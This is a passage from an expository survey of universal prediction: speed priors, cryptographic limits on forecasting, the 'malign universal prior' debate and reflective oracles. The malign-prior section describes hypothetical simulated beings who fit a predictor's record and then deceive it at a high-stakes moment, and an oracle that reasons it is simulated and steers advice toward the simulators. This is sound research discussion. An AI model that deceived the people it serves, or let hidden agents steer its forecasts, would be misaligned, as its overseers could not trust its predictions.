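The penalty depends only on the steps needed to print the record, so it may not show until the untested case comes up. A program might print 1s quickly for a thousand days and then need 2^100 steps to compute the next symbol. During the thousand days, it does as well as any equally fast rival of the same length. Its contribution falls by a factor of about 2^90 in the forecast for day 1,001, because the penalty then includes the time needed to print that day's symbol. A hypothesis can thus lose nearly all its influence on a prediction because its answer is slow to compute, whatever the answer is.

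### What the mixture loses

A time penalty weakens dominance, because the fraction that the mixture guarantees to a hypothesis shrinks as the hypothesis takes longer to run. The loss bound gains only a logarithmic term if the fraction shrinks like 1/n³, but it becomes useless if the fraction shrinks like 1/2^n. For example, if B is the true program, the variant's total loss on the first n symbols is guaranteed to be at most n + 10 bits, while a forecaster who gives every symbol a probability of 1/2 loses only n bits.

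Programs that merely store the data outweigh very slow programs that compute it. A program that copies out a stored record of n symbols needs about n bits and n steps, so its weight is around 2^(−n)/n. A 10-bit program that takes 4^n steps has a weight of 2^(−10)/4^n, which is far less once the record is long. The copying programs don't help predict the next symbol, since for each one that continues with a 0, another continues with a 1. So if a simple but extremely slow law generates the data, and no faster program predicts any of it, the forecasts may end up no better than guesses.

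The penalty also excludes future discoveries. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) examines how the shortest available program for an object gets shorter as the allowed running time increases. Under the prior that counts only program length, the chance of a further improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one, measured on a suitable scale. Under the speed prior, that chance is approximately zero from the start, so a forecaster who holds this prior does not expect anyone to find a shorter but slower explanation. Herrmann and Schmidhuber caution that this is partly an artefact of their time scale, which involves running times that grow faster than any computable function. With realistic running times, the difference between the two priors would be milder.

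### Whether nature is fast to compute

Schmidhuber defends the speed prior as a claim about the world. He supposes that our universe is the output of some computation, perhaps a by-product of a search for something else. Whoever runs the computation has limited resources, so they would sensibly use the fastest method of computing all possible universes, which is to run programs in Levin's phases. Observers should then expect to find themselves in a universe that appears in an early phase.

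He draws some bold predictions from this. True randomness would take unlimited computation, so the apparently random moments at which neutrons decay must come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, and widely separated decays may follow a common pattern. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. Schmidhuber acknowledges that these predictions go against mainstream physics, and that nobody can verify the one about duration. (Time penalties are also one reply to the argument that we probably live in a simulation.)

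The argument assumes a programmer with limited computing resources, which is itself an untested and fairly elaborate hypothesis. Science has succeeded with laws that are fast to compute, and this gives the hypothesis some support, but less than it might seem to. Scientists can only check laws whose consequences they can compute, so the laws they have confirmed would be fast even if many others were slow.

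Quantum physics may also be a counterexample, because the best general methods known for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A quantum computer could be much faster, so whether nature counts as fast to compute may depend on the reference machine. This dependence is worse than the one in the invariance theorem. Even between ordinary machines, a change of machine can turn n steps into n², so with a time penalty it can shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor that keeps growing as the record gets longer.

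A more modest defence, which does not depend on any claim about nature, is that a forecaster cannot use a hypothesis whose predictions arrive after the events they predict, and may as well leave it out. This seems right as advice about what to compute, but it does not justify the confidence that results. At symbol 30 in the example, the penalty not only sets B aside as impractical but also raises A to near certainty. A forecaster who could not run B in time, but knew that it was the shorter program and fitted equally well, would have good reason to stay unsure about A.

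### Prediction and cryptography

Even fast programs can also be hard for a forecaster with limited time to find. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows an efficient general method for recovering the primes from the product. If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can turn any of them into a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses.

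Suppose a generator and its seed together make a 1,000-bit program that produces a million symbols, and the rival hypothesis is a fair coin. Each symbol halves the coin's weight relative to the generator's, so after a little over a thousand symbols the generator has more weight, even with a mild time penalty. From then on, the exact mixture predicts almost perfectly. But an efficient algorithm that made those predictions would distinguish the string from coin tosses, which no efficient algorithm can do. So no efficient algorithm can compute the mixture's forecasts, even though the true program is short and fast.

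The data have tested the two hypotheses here, but a forecaster with limited time cannot tell which one passed. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's proposal to look for a pattern in neutron decay. If the generator behind the decay were good enough for cryptography, physicists could collect any realistic amount of data and still see only noise. Schmidhuber concedes that such a generator might be hard to find.

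*The program is still there* (2026) gives a precise version of the problem for searches. If one-way functions exist, then for all sufficiently large N there are strings of N bits that all have fast programs of roughly √N bits, but no polynomial-time search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, these lengths are about a thousand bits and half a million bits. If P = NP, however, a search could find the shortest fast program by working out its bits one at a time.

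In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) limited a universal machine with random input to T steps and defined M_T(x) as the probability that its output starts with x. They stated that efficient algorithms can estimate M_T for typical data from any efficient source if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can sample continuations of a record with about the probabilities that the time-limited mixture gives them. The universal machine, run for only T steps, is an easily computed function from random bits to output. The algorithm can therefore work backwards from the record to an input that would have produced it, chosen nearly at random among all such inputs. Running the machine on that input then gives a continuation. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) formally states the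 backwards step as the ability to sample a random input that matches a given output.

Impagliazzo and Levin noted that limits on memory behave differently. Computing a mixture over programs that use at most a given amount of memory needs only a constant multiple of that memory, whether or not one-way functions exist, but it may take exponential time.

Their paper left out the details of the proof. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied them and worked out how much data the method needs. If an efficient process has a description of d bits, the time-limited mixture gives every record at least 2^(−d) times the probability that the process gives it, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The usual loss bound therefore applies. At a randomly chosen point in the record, the forecast is within ε of the true probabilities with probability 1 −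 δ if the record has at least about d/(δε²) symbols. With d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is a million symbols, times a constant.

The computational depth of a string x measures how much the time limit lowers its probability. It is the difference between −log₂ of the time-limited probability of x and its unrestricted complexity K(x), and it is large when nearly all the short programs for x are slow. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a fast process has a probability of at most about t × 2^(−k) of producing a string with a depth above k, where t is the time limit. So a forecaster who knows that the data come from a fast process loses little by ignoring slow programs. The forecaster can't learn this by computing the depth of the data, though, because depth depends on K and no program can compute it.

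Pessiland is a possible world in which many problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. Russell Impagliazzo considered it the worst of five such worlds because it would offer neither fast algorithms nor secure cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima reply that it would be a "wonderland" for machine learning, since a single method could learn from any efficient source.

Nobody has proved whether one-way functions exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira from October 2026, still lists the question as open. Most cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, and a proof that they do would also show that P ≠ NP. Researchers have found other conditions equivalent to their existence. Liu and Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist, and universal extrapolation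 is therefore infeasible, exactly when it is hard, for a typical random string, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints it within a polynomial time limit.

Recent work examines how much prediction is possible in either case. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes learning that needs only approximate samples from the time-limited universal distribution and never calculates its probabilities. Such samples are easy to get by tossing coins to choose a program and running it for T steps. Samples that agree with a given record are much harder to get, and to get them, Hirahara and Nanashima's method requires that one-way functions not exist.

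Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, prove two further results. The first is that if an efficient algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest fast program for every string, then a polynomial-time algorithm can predict the output of every efficient random process, including processes whose descriptions would be hard to generate. The second needs no unproven assumption. They construct a family of polynomial-time predictors whose members can predict the bits of a source to within every fixed tolerance whenever any polynomial-time algorithm can. Polynomial-time prediction of this kind is possible exactly when the source can be compressed block by block into fast programs that can read the earlier blocks and whose total length is close to the theoretical minimum.

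Sterkenburg objected that the universal mixture is supposed to match every usable prediction method but is not itself usable. The predictors in this family are usable in principle, but Hirahara and Nanashima say they may be too slow in practice, and the right one depends on the source. The guarantee also allows poor forecasts at a small fixed share of positions, so it may not cover the one late symbol at which a hypothesis differs from its rivals.

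## Hypotheses that contain reasoners

A program that prints a thousand 1s and then 0s needs extra bits to specify the number one thousand, and those bits reduce its weight. In 2016, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described programs that might make a similar switch with almost no extra bits. Such a program simulates a world where intelligent beings evolve, and their actions determine its output. If they copy someone's data exactly and then depart from it at a moment they choose, the program doesn't have to specify that moment.

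Until then the program fits the record perfectly, so it keeps its prior odds against every other program that fits. Christiano's blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* argued that programs like this may have most of the weight when someone uses a universal mixture for an important decision. Writers in this debate call a prior "malign" if such beings control a large part of its predictions. Their arguments are informal, and most appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

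### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of those beings discover that a short program could generate their world, and want to influence people elsewhere who predict with a universal mixture.
3. They can control a part of their world that a short program would read as its output.
4. They work out what data such people have, write those data there, and continue with whatever symbols serve their aims.
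5. Specifying all this takes fewer bits than specifying the true source of the data.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of a prediction worth influencing. People feed a predictor bits from a sensor, and the next bits will come from a person who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. A good prediction gives them the results of that thinking a year early, and anyone who controls the prediction can choose the advice they get.

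For the first premise, Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers have written it in between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for saying which cell to read and how often. The total, rounded up, is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody knows whether a pattern that small would lead to intelligent life, and Xu's range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes. That range spans nearly 8,000 bits, and a difference of only 30 bits changes the odds in this comparison by a factor of a billion.

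Xu defends the fifth premise against the natural objection that a detour through another world ought to make a program longer. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is to put ordinary Python in quotes and pass it to exec. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all its shortest programs would bypass them.

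Xu also considers the objection that a program which predicts well and then misleads must be longer than one which only predicts well. This is true of the program with the thousand 1s, whose code must include the switch. A program that simulates a world doesn't need code for the switch, because it contains only the laws and starting state that eventually produce beings, who can decide to mislead for their own reasons.

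### Counting the bits

The alternative to a program that contains reasoners is the direct hypothesis, which simulates our universe and reads the data from the camera or sensor that recorded them. Xu notes that simulating the whole universe may take a shorter program than simulating the Earth alone, because the universe probably had a simpler beginning. Most of the program's length would then go to specifying which sensor to read.

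Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Dai assumes that both worlds have the same laws, so that the lengths are

direct: K(laws) + K(our starting state) + K(place of the sensor)

with reasoners: K(laws) + K(their starting state) + K(place of their copy).

The description of each starting state and place takes what comes before it as given. The laws cancel, and if the starting states are about equally simple, the result depends on whether the sensor or the copy is easier to locate. The following table uses invented numbers throughout to break down the description length needed to locate each one.

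| Part of the description | Direct hypothesis | Reasoner hypothesis | Basis for a real estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 200 bits | 200 bits | Partial, from known physics |
| Picking the sensor out of everything a program could read | 150 bits | none | Very rough |
| Finding a place that the beings control | none | 30 bits | None |
| The chance that they make the attempt, 1 in 1,000 | none | 10 bits | None |
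| Picking this record out of those that guide important decisions | none | 80 bits | None |
| Total | 350 bits | 320 bits | |

If beings make the attempt only with some probability, their weight is multiplied by that probability, so the reduction can be expressed in bits. Christiano noted in a later exchange that beings who make the attempt with a probability of 1% lose only about 7 bits.

The saving comes from the difference between 150 and 80 bits. The direct hypothesis has to single out one sensor among all the places where a program could look for data, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The beings ignore such places and copy only records that matter to someone's decision. Participants call this saving the anthropic update. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to a billion uses a reference machine that makes the beings' own world especially simple, and that perhaps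 one decision in a thousand is important, so the beings would save 30 to 40 bits by concentrating on those cases.

In the table, the reasoner hypothesis is 30 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about a billion to one. If the chance of an attempt were one in a quadrillion instead of one in a thousand, that row would add 50 bits, and the direct hypothesis would be favored by about a thousand to one. Which hypothesis gets nearly all the weight therefore depends on a single number that nobody can estimate.

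Xu also compares the number of bits needed to specify the simulated world with the size of the record, which would contain at least a megabyte of information by the time anyone used the mixture for an important decision. But the odds depend only on the difference in length between the two hypotheses. Both have to account for the same megabyte, so the size of the record doesn't make a difference of a few hundred bits negligible.

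### Could the true source be as short?

Wyeth first rejected the argument because beings who want to influence us also have to specify our planet. He changed his mind partly because a universal mixture does not assume that its data belong to a predictor inside the world it describes. The direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify this, while in the reasoner hypothesis most of that information follows from the beings' interest in decision-makers. He still guesses that the mixture probably isn't malign in practice.

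In a review of Xu's post, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argues that each hypothesis in the mixture predicts the data that one predictor receives. A theory of physics therefore also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world those data appear and how to read them. Beings can shorten this rule by writing the data in the simplest place they can control. Kosoy concludes that the problem would affect any powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations of its own observations, whether or not it uses a universal mixture.

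A program could also get the saving without any beings, by searching simulated worlds for records that guide important decisions and printing one of them. Using the table's figures, it would need 200 bits for laws and a starting state, 80 bits to choose the record, and additional bits to define an important decision. If that definition took fewer than 40 bits, the program would be shorter than the reasoner hypothesis, and nobody inside it would have a reason to mislead anyone.

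Christiano doubts that such a rule would win. In the exchange under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), he challenged critics to describe a rule that reads a camera's data and that he could not beat with a simpler rule that reads something an advanced civilisation controls. Neither side has written out its rule in a programming language and counted the bits, so the fifth premise still rests on intuition.

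### Could the beings control the output?

Michael Cohen, who wrote the *Response*, objects that beings in a simulated world cannot see which parts of it the program outputs. He imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The beings might work out every law of their world and still have no evidence about these instructions. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, so guessing all 80 instructions would take about 127 bits.

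Christiano replied that the beings need not guess the whole set. Most sets of output instructions produce rubbish, so they are irrelevant to any hypothesis that fits real data. The beings can also write the same message in many places, such as the highest-energy events they can cause or clumps of matter the size of stars. A reader of nostalgebraist's 2024 post on the argument suggested a more modest version, in which a civilisation sends a rocket to the centre of its universe with a plaque reading "the answer to all your questions is Spongebob".

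The direct hypothesis has the same difficulty. If our world were a Game of Life, a file on a hard disk would be an irregular pattern of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read it. Christiano is right that we should compare a random camera with the best place a civilisation could choose. But a simple reading rule may start at time 0, long before any beings exist, and they cannot change what it has already read. A later starting time takes extra bits to specify. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, and that the direct hypothesis needs a starting time too.

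### Predicting an uncomputable prior

The beings also have to work out which records to write. A universal mixture is uncomputable, so they can neither calculate its predictions nor exactly simulate anyone who uses it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, infers that they could only study people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe to output a few symbols is extremely slow, so the beings would have little influence over the substitute. They would still have influence over the universal mixture, but they could not calculate its predictions.

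Timing is also a problem. If the substitute runs the beings' own program, their simulation of it contains a slower copy of themselves. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the beings could change the output, that moment may be far in the beings' past.

One reply compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the government trusts without building a second government and hiring nine more experts. nostalgebraist answered that small approximations sometimes change everything. For example, air flowing past a wing forms a very thin boundary layer, and a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing wrong.

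The beings may need less than this objection assumes. Without knowing the mixture's exact probabilities, they could simulate another world up to the moment when someone first consults the mixture, copy the record, and add the continuation they prefer. By the second consultation, the record may depend on the mixture's first answer, which they can't compute. They would have to guess it, with a penalty of up to one bit per binary symbol. The direct hypothesis is also a computable program and would incur the same penalty, so the odds between the two need not change. The objection is therefore stronger against claims that the beings could steer a long series of decisions than against the claim that they could influence the first.

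Even the first attempt requires a motive and a lot of computation. The beings could spend the same resources on things they value at home, and they would never learn whether the attempt had worked. If people everywhere concluded that the mixture was unsafe and stopped using it, the beings would have nothing to influence. Xu notes that this depends on everyone reaching the same conclusion, including civilisations with far more computing power.

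### Rival groups

Different civilisations would want different things, so their influences might cancel out. Xu replies that, on a particular reference machine, a difference of a few bits can give one simple world most of the influence, and that few civilisations may care about any given decision. A hundred equal rivals could also each act with probability 1%, or they could bargain. Christiano expects bargains if the competition is mainly between such civilisations, since fighting over the forecasts would waste resources.

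Cancellation would protect people from control more than from error. Suppose the direct hypothesis predicts a 1, and two groups with almost all the weight predict opposite symbols with equal strength. The mixture then gives each symbol a probability of about 1/2. Neither group controls the forecast, but it loses nearly everything the direct hypothesis could contribute.

### What each divergence costs

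A group that misleads the forecaster loses weight as soon as the true symbol arrives. Suppose the record has narrowed the mixture to the two hypotheses in the table, and the direct one is true. The direct hypothesis starts 30 bits behind, so by the usual limit the forecaster can make at most 30 wrong guesses, no matter how the beings time them.

Xu's example of a prediction that the beings would want to influence is the answer to "Which program should we write and run next?" Thirty errors would hardly matter to a weather forecaster, but one bad answer to this question might let the beings install a program that serves their aims, and later corrections could come too late.

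Dai suggests that the beings could stop each simulation after it departs from our world and use the computer to start another from an untouched copy. The simulations' combined weight would then never decline relative to ours. This appears to be a mistake. When the true continuation arrives, a group loses weight exactly equal to the probability it gave to the false one, measured as a share of the whole mixture. Starting later simulations does not replace that weight, because they have only the weight that the prior already gave them. A group can therefore substantially affect the forecasts only by losing weight.

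Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting. The moments at which the beings might intervene need short descriptions, so they become rare, as do the likely places for a change in a long run of 1s. The mixture should eventually give little weight to being in a simulation whose makers intervene. But Wyeth adds that the complexity of these moments grows very slowly, so the possibility of an intervention could affect decisions for many years. If the false prediction concerns an action that nobody takes, no observed symbol ever contradicts it, and the group loses no weight.

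### A penalty on running time

The reasoner hypothesis is slow even compared with other hypotheses that simulate a universe, because the beings have to evolve, take control of their surroundings, work out their own physics and then simulate other worlds. Under a speed prior that penalizes each doubling of running time by one bit, the 30-bit lead in the table disappears if the reasoner hypothesis takes more than about a billion times as many steps as the direct one. That seems likely if the beings have to simulate our world in detail, but less certain if they find shortcuts.

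The penalty also applies to the direct hypothesis, which runs an entire universe to reach one sensor. If that takes 2^400 steps, the penalty adds 400 bits to the program's 350, for a total of 750. A rough model of the sensor's surroundings that takes 700 bits and 2^20 steps has a total of 720, so it gets about a billion times as much weight if it fits the record equally well. A commenter on Wyeth's post objects to strict time limits for the same reason, saying that they usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The forecaster would lose the true source of the data along with the beings, and would depend on approximations that may fail in conditions unlike those in the record.

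Even this may not remove every reasoner. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program may work by searching for another program and running it, and that the second program need not avoid wasted effort. It might spend some of its time pursuing its own aims. Kosoy thinks a predictor can have the problem without simulating other universes, as long as it can reason well about which universes are likely to contain simulations of it.

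Another commenter on Wyeth's post defended a mixture over programs of at most N bits that run for at most T steps, because it satisfies the usual loss bound for every program within those limits. The bound holds, but it limits only the total loss. It doesn't exclude a program containing a reasoner, which can predict well on average and make its few errors when they would benefit the reasoner most. The critic who made this point said they might pay $400 for an explanation of why they were wrong.

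### Using the mixture only when errors are cheap

If the beings care only about important decisions, people could use the mixture only for trivial ones. The beings would gain almost nothing by trying to influence tomorrow's lunch menu, so in the table the chance of an attempt would fall and the corresponding number of bits would rise. Xu is not sure this would be enough, because some beings might value accurate prediction for its own sake. They could do very well on unimportant questions, and might prefer our world to become more predictable.

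This remedy rules out using the mixture for the decisions where a good forecast would help most. A long record of success on low-stakes questions would not make it safe to use on a high-stakes one, since beings who were waiting for an important decision would also have predicted every low-stakes one correctly. People would also have to recognise low-stakes questions in advance. A thousand small forecasts that together set a company's investment policy may be worth influencing even if no single one is.

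David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, proposes weighting each hypothesis by how much the decision matters if it is true. In his story, people ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The oracle decides that it is probably in a short simulation, run by beings who want to influence oracles like it. It expects the simulators' values to be closer to the aliens', so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in. Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for the probability of an observation when they cared about the consequences.

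In the table's example, the reasoner hypothesis is 2^30 times as probable as the direct one. If the decision affects 2^40 times as much in a real universe as in a short simulation, the direct hypothesis matters about a thousand times more to the choice. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself and says he mostly bets as if he lived outside any simulation, although he often thinks he is probably in one.

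Weighting by stakes helps someone make a decision, but it does not make the forecast any less distorted. It also requires a common scale for what matters in different worlds, and an enormous stake on that scale can outweigh a very low probability. The beings might be able to create such a stake. Matolcsi concedes in a footnote that simulated people could receive rewards in the outer universe, which might be much larger than ours.

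## Oracles and limits on oracle calls

The beings in that argument could not calculate the forecasts they wanted to influence, because no program can compute a universal mixture. The mixture's list of hypotheses contains everything that a computer can approximate from below. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent that plans with the mixture cannot be approximated from below, so a world that contains such an agent is missing from the list and has a weight of 0.

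### The grain of truth problem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the idea of a grain of truth in 1993, in a study of infinitely repeated games. In their study, players who plan by Bayes's rule learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this can hold. The class has to include the best strategy for a player who doesn't know which strategies in the class the others are using.

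*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a small class of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. The strategies are for the prisoner's dilemma, repeated forever. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best plan against such an opponent is to pick a round to start defecting, and that plan is also in the class.

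The class loses this property if it also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against someone who may be playing tit for tat, the best reply can be to cooperate right after they defect, in order to restore cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. Adding one that does may change the best reply again, because players then have to prepare for the new strategy too.

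Enlarging the universal mixture to include programs with halting oracles runs into the same problem. A halting oracle is a device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A program with a halting oracle can compute the universal mixture over ordinary programs, so it can also imitate someone who predicts with that mixture. But no program on the enlarged list can compute the mixture over that list. Kusum notes that the same thing happens with every deterministic oracle.

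Two programs cannot always predict each other by simulation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives the example of a game in which two players each pick heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player's program runs the other's to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. Even if the programs could predict each other perfectly, no pair of definite choices would be stable, because the loser could win by switching.

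### The query and the liar program

One solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Each query is about whether a program T, given a record x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a fraction p. T may query the same oracle while it runs. The oracle is reflective if its answers are correct for all such programs, including those whose behaviour depends on its answers.

A definition of the oracle must cover programs that may never output anything. For each program and record, there must be a number q that is at least the probability of a 1 and at most 1 minus the probability of a 0. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer either way or at random. When the program always outputs something, q is the probability of a 1.

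The liar program shows why the oracle needs random answers. The program queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is no and 0 if the answer is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes a equal to 1.
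- If a is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 1 with a probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes a equal to 0.
- If a is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. If the query used 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3.

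### Why a consistent oracle exists

The paradox must be solved for infinitely many programs at once, since they may all ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can answer consistently for all of them. They start with two lists of guesses. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the second gives the probability that each program outputs 1, which is the program's value. A program's value must equal its value one step later, averaged over the coin toss or oracle answer if that step involves one. The oracle must answer yes to a query if the program's value is above the query's threshold p, and no if it is below p.

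Applying these rules to one pair of lists yields a set of permitted new pairs. A fixed-point theorem that goes back to Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some pair belongs to the set it yields, and that pair describes a reflective oracle. For the theorem to apply, the oracle must be free to randomise when the value equals p, because a sudden jump from yes to no could leave the rules without a consistent solution.

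The proof also shows how non-halting programs get their values. If a program loops forever without calling the oracle, the rules require only that its value stay the same from one step to the next, so the value can be any number between 0 and 1.

The first proof used a fixed-point theorem, which gives no method for finding the oracle, and left open whether any computation could approximate one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that approximates an oracle. Stage k covers only the first k queries and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). At stage 3, for example, three queries with nine possible values each give 729 candidates. The search runs the programs in these queries for k steps and rejects any candidate that the results contradict. It then looks for a more precise version of a surviving candidate, and goes back to try another if there is none.

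The existence theorem ensures that the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and the answers therefore converge. The resulting oracle is limit computable, like the forecasts of the ordinary universal mixture.

A computer can approximate a reflective oracle, which answers questions about every program. A reflective oracle gives less information than a halting oracle, since a yes may only reflect the value assigned to a program that never stops. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt. If one could, another program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself and then output the opposite. That output would be certain, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, and it would be wrong.

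### The mixture joins its own class

The number q completes a program by giving a 1 probability q and a 0 probability 1 − q, so that the two sum to 1. A program can find q by binary search, querying the oracle on whether the probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries locate q to within about a thousandth. If a query tests q itself, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to q.

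Completion turns every program into a proper measure, and the mixture over these measures can itself be one of them. The obstacle in the ordinary case was that the probability of the next symbol is a ratio, whose top and bottom a computer can approximate only from below. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, remove it with a program, Q, that has access to its own text:

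1. Q approximates from below the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the completed programs give to the record followed by a particular next symbol.
2. It uses the oracle to find the probability that its own completed version gives to the record so far, and divides the sum by this.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. As the lower bounds for the possible next symbols rise, Q assigns each of them more of the interval, and it outputs the symbol whose share turns out to contain the random number.
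4. If the number never falls into any share, Q runs forever and the oracle completes it.

Step 2 is not circular, because it concerns only the record so far, not the symbol Q is about to output. Q can now compute the denominator to any precision, so the whole ratio can be approximated from below. Completion can only raise Q's probabilities. Q therefore dominates every completed program and is itself one of them.

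Putnam's opponent used the mixture's forecasts to always do the opposite, so it could not be a program and had no weight. With a reflective oracle, a short program can play this role. It can query the oracle about whether Q gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, then write the less probable symbol. This program is on the list, so Q's forecasts must converge to its behaviour. If the forecast for a 1 were above 1/2, the opponent would certainly write 0, and if it were below 1/2, the opponent would certainly write 1. Either way, the forecast would be off by more than 1/2. With probability 1, the forecast is therefore exactly 1/2 from some point on, and the oracle's answers approach a fair coin flip. Q still cannot predict which symbol the opponent will write, but its forecast is now correct because the opponent's moves are random.

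An agent can also use the oracle to choose the best action. To compare two actions with values V₁ and V₂, both between 0 and 1, the agent takes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. Estimating the two values separately would not be enough, because estimates cannot confirm an exact tie, however precise they are. If the values are tied, the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because the actions are equally good.

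So the best policy for the mixture is a program with access to the oracle, and the mixture gives positive weight to worlds that contain such agents. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it focused on players who don't know which game they are in. Their own paper supplies one.

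Earlier results had suggested that no such class was possible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, a class of strategies cannot have four attractive properties at once. One of these, purity, requires that for every random strategy, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks an action to which the random one gives at least a certain probability. The class of strategies that can query a reflective oracle lacks this property. In round t, one of its members queries the oracle to find which action program number t is more likely to take, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so in the round with its number it takes an action to which this member gives zero probability.

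### Rules that cover only part of the data

Kusum uses the fact that the mixture is in its own class to prove results about prediction. Her basic theorem is that any measure a program can compute from the mixture's forecasts also belongs to the class, and that on every sequence the mixture's total loss exceeds that measure's by at most the length of the program plus a constant. If a rival forecaster copies the mixture most of the time and changes only the forecasts it has information about, its advantage is therefore limited by the length of the instructions for the changes.

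This helps with rules that cover only some of the data, like the earlier rule of repeated bits. Kusum considers rules that give a range for the probability of the next 1, such as "after a wet day, the chance of another is between 20% and 40%". The range can depend on the record, and can be 0 to 1 where the rule doesn't apply.

Let d be the distance from a forecast to the permitted range, which is 0 if the forecast lies inside it. If the true process obeys the rule, then

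the expected sum of d² over all forecasts ≤ (K(rule) + C) × (ln 2)/2,

where C does not depend on the rule. If K(rule) + C is 100 bits, the sum is at most about 35. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is then at most about 3,500, over an infinite sequence. The process need not be computable.

The proof compares the mixture with a rival that copies each forecast inside the range and moves every other forecast to the nearest end. Moving a forecast by d lowers the rival's expected loss by at least 2d². The rival's total advantage is limited, so the mixture's forecasts cannot stay outside the range by a fixed amount forever. A similar bound holds for claims about the next m bits, such as "at least two of the next seven days will be wet", but it is roughly m times as large.

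If the rule fixes some bits exactly, the probability the mixture gives to the correct bits tends to 1. If the rule fixes the bits' probabilities, the mixture's forecasts for those bits converge to those probabilities with probability 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether the normalised Solomonoff mixture learns rules that fix probabilities. Kusum answers this for the reflective version but not for the original.

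A similar argument shows that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If the mixture keeps returning to forecasts between 30% and 40% for a 1, the share of those forecasts followed by a 1 ends up between 30% and 40%, provided that forecasts near the ends of the range count for less. If the share stayed too high, a rival that raised all these forecasts slightly would gain an unlimited advantage.

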